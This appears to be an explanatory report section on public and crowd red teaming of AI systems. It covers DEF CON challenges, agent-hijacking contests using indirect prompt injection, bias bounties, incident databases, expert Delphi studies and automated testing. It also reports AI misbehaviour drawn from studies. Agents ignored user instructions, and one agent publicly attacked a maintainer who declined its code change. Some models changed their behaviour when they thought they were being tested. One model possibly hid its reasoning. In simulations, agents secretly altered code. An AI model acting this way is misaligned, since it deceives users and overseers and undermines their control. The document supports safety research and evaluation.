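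AI systems are less suitable for crowd testing. People need access to the system, and the company that owns it decides who gets access and when. They also need a way to confirm what they find. Foldit scores every structure automatically, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer could be a rare slip or a sign of a general fault. Somebody then has to sort the reports, which takes time and often specialist knowledge. The flaw also has to appear before it does serious harm. Testers can find bad medical advice by asking a chatbot for some, but they may miss a fault that appears only once a system controls something important.

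### Public red teaming

Red teaming means testing an AI system by looking for harmful or faulty behaviour. At DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tested eight language models over two and a half days in August 2023, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports that 220 of them were community college students. Participants earned points for making a model do specific things, such as show bias against a group of people. The organisers accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or about 42%, according to their figures in *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.

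The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) concluded that such events could help identify AI risks at scale. The counts are weak evidence of that. The organisers set 21 challenges in advance, so participants mostly produced examples of faults that somebody already had in mind, and many of the 2,702 examples may have shown the same fault.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) is the organisers' account of the following year's event, which was more open. The 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A flaw meant behaviour that contradicted the model's published documentation, which deliberately claimed too much. Participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

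The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because the report gave one example of a known weakness instead of evidence of a systematic failure. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic flaw. If a systematic flaw takes more than ten times as long to demonstrate, a participant earns more by collecting single examples, and people began to mass-produce them. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying $50 for the most common kind. But they thought the small prizes had kept one security engineer from giving up. He went on to demonstrate systematic flaws and earned $2,350 in total.

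Most participants tried to get past OLMo's safety filter. A policy researcher instead noticed that the documentation seemed to endorse using OLMo for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The developers changed the documentation. This is the event's best example of someone with a different background finding something others had overlooked, but the danger was not new. A public database already listed two incidents from 2023 in which lawyers had filed court papers citing cases that an AI had made up, and the developers had already advised against using the model for legal advice in another document.

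More recent competitions have offered more money for narrower tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Participants tried to make 22 models misbehave while the models were acting as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Some of the models were unreleased, so the contest could reveal flaws before they reached the public. In another competition, participants tested whether attackers could hijack agents by planting instructions in material the agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 67,634 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

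All those successes fell within 37 kinds of misbehaviour that the organisers had chosen. The results help developers compare models and strengthen their defences, but they reveal little about dangers nobody had listed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) review 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and conclude that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find.

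Programmes called bounties don't always involve a search for flaws either. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), the security company Bugcrowd launched a service in 2024 that rewards outsiders for finding biases in language models. The non-profit Humane Intelligence planned a series of ten bias bounty challenges, but one, run with the Indian Forest Service, asked participants to work out where trees could be planted.

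### Reports from everyday use

People also come across faults without looking for them, and several public databases collect these incidents. The best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely heavily on news reports, so they overrepresent newsworthy events, and an incident can take weeks or months to appear.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched users' own reports for signs of scheming. It defines scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend, but it also counted behaviour with only one of those features, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X. A language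 model kept 183,420 as possibly relevant, and a stronger one judged that 895 contained credible evidence. Removing duplicates left 698 separate incidents.

The AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of these cases. The OECD's monitor did record the study, but as a single AI-written entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), that covers nearly 700 cases. The number of entries in such a database is therefore a poor guide to how often AI goes wrong.

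| Source of reports | Participants | Reports | Accepted | Who chose what to look for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 | 2,702 | Organisers (21 challenges) |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 | 200 | – | Participants, guided by the documentation |
| Competition on hijacking agents | 464 | 67,634 | 8,648 | Organisers (37 behaviours) |
| Posts on X | – | 183,420 | 895 | Users, then filtered for scheming |

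Most of the 698 incidents were minor. On the researchers' nine-point scale for the strength of the evidence, 516 scored 5, the lowest score they counted, and only one scored 8. In that case, an AI agent proposed a change to widely used software, and when the volunteer maintainer declined it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Many other incidents may have been ordinary errors, since a user often can't tell whether an agent deleted files because it misunderstood an instruction or ignored one.

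Shaffer Shane and colleagues began with ten kinds of behaviour that researchers had already seen in experiments, and found real examples of five, including deception and agents giving themselves extra permissions. In this study, experts identified these dangers first, and the crowd showed that they also occurred outside the laboratory.

The researchers also list three behaviours that they believe nobody had described before. Some coding assistants kept trying to publish code after users had told them not to. Some models wrongly concluded that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. One model seemed to be hiding its reasoning from a second model that was supposed to summarise it for the user. This last behaviour would be the most worrying, but the only evidence is a screenshot that the researchers couldn't verify. Theorists had also long worried about something similar. The crowd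 therefore contributed only a few new leads for experts to test.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while the number of possibly relevant posts grew only 1.7-fold. More people were using agents by then, and they may have become better at documenting problems, so the increase doesn't prove that AI systems had become more inclined to scheme.

### Laypeople, experts and AI testers

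Few studies give laypeople, experts and AI the same task. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) asked all three to imagine risks rather than find flaws in a working system. They chose four uses of AI, including a toy and a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative. AI agents, 42 experts and 42 laypeople each listed the consequences of a use, then the consequences of those consequences, and so on. For example, families might start talking to griefbots, then sue one another over misuse of the bots, and eventually overwhelm the courts.

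The agents produced 103 different risks that affected society as a whole. Experts named fewer risks, and theirs were usually narrower but more likely. Laypeople's concerns were more emotional and also tended to be narrower. But when seven leading specialists reviewed 85 of the agents' risks, they added 19 that the agents had missed.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents. The researchers had filtered the agents' ideas to keep risks to society as a whole, and different experts rated the agents' risks and the people's. More importantly, nobody knows which of these risks will happen, so the study can't show whose warnings are most accurate. It does show that the three groups think of different risks, which is a good reason to ask all of them.

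AI testers have a clearer record on tasks with a definite answer. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Users chose their own methods, so those who automated may have been more skilled. People working by hand were sometimes faster on challenges that required creativity.

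### Listing dangers in advance

Organisers can also ask people to identify risks before anything goes wrong. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

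The experts rated 24 risks. The five they considered most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The order of these five means little, because their average scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. When the experts named their three greatest worries, no risk appeared on more than 27% of their lists.

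This method ranked dangers that had already been identified rather than finding new ones. The 24 risks came from an earlier project that had sorted 1,725 entries from 74 existing lists. One of the 24 was harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale covered only harm to people, their institutions and the environment. The experts struggled to rate that risk, and the researchers left it out of their main charts. A new danger that didn't fit the scale would have been just as hard to rate.

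Other expert exercises have also produced mostly familiar warnings. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* is an example of horizon scanning, in which experts look for early signs of future problems. Its ten priority risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, disinformation and concentration of power. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a policy Delphi, which looks for disagreements as well as consensus, to identify tensions in how Europe governs AI. Fröhling and colleagues cite workshops in which laypeople, rather than experts, imagined how generative AI might affect education, public services and the arts.

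It is too early to check the Delphi study against events, because its ratings cover the period to September 2030. Even then, a broad heading such as "false information" will fit so many incidents that it can hardly be wrong. A better test would use specific warnings, and count how many later incidents they had described and how many warnings did not come true.

### Too many reports

Public testing can produce more reports than people have time to read. Spending two minutes on each of the 183,420 posts that passed Shaffer Shane and colleagues' first filter would take one person more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The judges at DEF CON in 2024 also needed legal experts for some reports, and they warn that a more varied crowd would require more kinds of expertise. So the variety that makes a crowd useful also makes its reports harder to check. McGregor and colleagues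 suggest screening submissions by each person's past record, as Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. That saves time but could filter out a newcomer with an unusual find.

Duplicates add to the work, but they can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose a company's experts find 40 flaws and a crowd, working separately, finds 50, with 20 flaws on both lists. The crowd has found half of the flaws the experts found. If it has also found half of all the others, there are about 100 flaws in total. The two groups have found 70 between them, so about 30 remain. Ecologists use a similar method to count wild animals. The estimate will usually be too low, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws, and it leaves out any flaw that neither group could have triggered.

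McGregor and colleagues point out that publishing the details of a flaw helps users protect themselves but can also help attackers before the developer has fixed it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that developers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the exercises it reviewed, and that there were no standards for what to disclose. One compromise is to tell the developer privately and publish later. This works well for a flaw the developer can fix quickly, but less well for one shared by many companies' models, because more people need to know about it and any of them could leak it.

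### What outsiders cannot reach

Members of the public can't find a danger that arises only during training or inside a company, however many of them are looking. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no examples of models deliberately doing badly on tests or pretending during training to share their developers' aims. They explain that these behaviours occur only in testing and training, which users never see. Most users also can't tell whether a model's stated reasoning is the real basis for its answer.

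A small team of experts can create situations that users are unlikely to encounter. In 2026, researchers reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that AI agents in simulations had secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions and coached people to reveal confidential information. The researchers present these as early warnings, not real incidents. Experts can look for a danger before it has harmed anyone, but they have to think of the situation first. Users encounter situations that nobody planned, but sometimes they discover a danger only after it has caused harm.

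Companies could narrow this gap by letting outsiders test unreleased models, as some did in the 2025 competition, or by publishing incidents from their internal use. Either would give more people a chance to notice a problem, but the company would still decide what outsiders could see.

### How much of the work AI now does

Of the 228 red-teaming works that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 described automated methods and 38 described testing by people. Most of the research effort is going into automated methods, but these figures overstate how far AI has replaced human testers, because researchers are more likely to publish a new automated method than another round of manual testing.

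AI can also sort the reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had two human experts score 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The best of nine language models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.77 against the experts' combined judgement. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers chose the best model using the same 52 posts, and a combined judgement is easier to match than one person's. Even so, the result suggests that AI can do much of the sorting that once limited how large a crowd an organiser could use.

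Zhang and Suh (2025) write in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that automated testing also spares people from reading large amounts of disturbing material. But they warn that relying on it too heavily can leave human testers with less freedom to use their own judgement.

Automated testers still depend on people to decide what counts as a danger. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that when a tool has no data on a new subject, experts from many fields must supply the first examples. Feffer and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions affects how often automated attacks succeed. An automated tester can try thousands of variations on a known problem, but if its instructions describe only familiar harms, it is likely to miss the same new dangers as the people who wrote the instructions.
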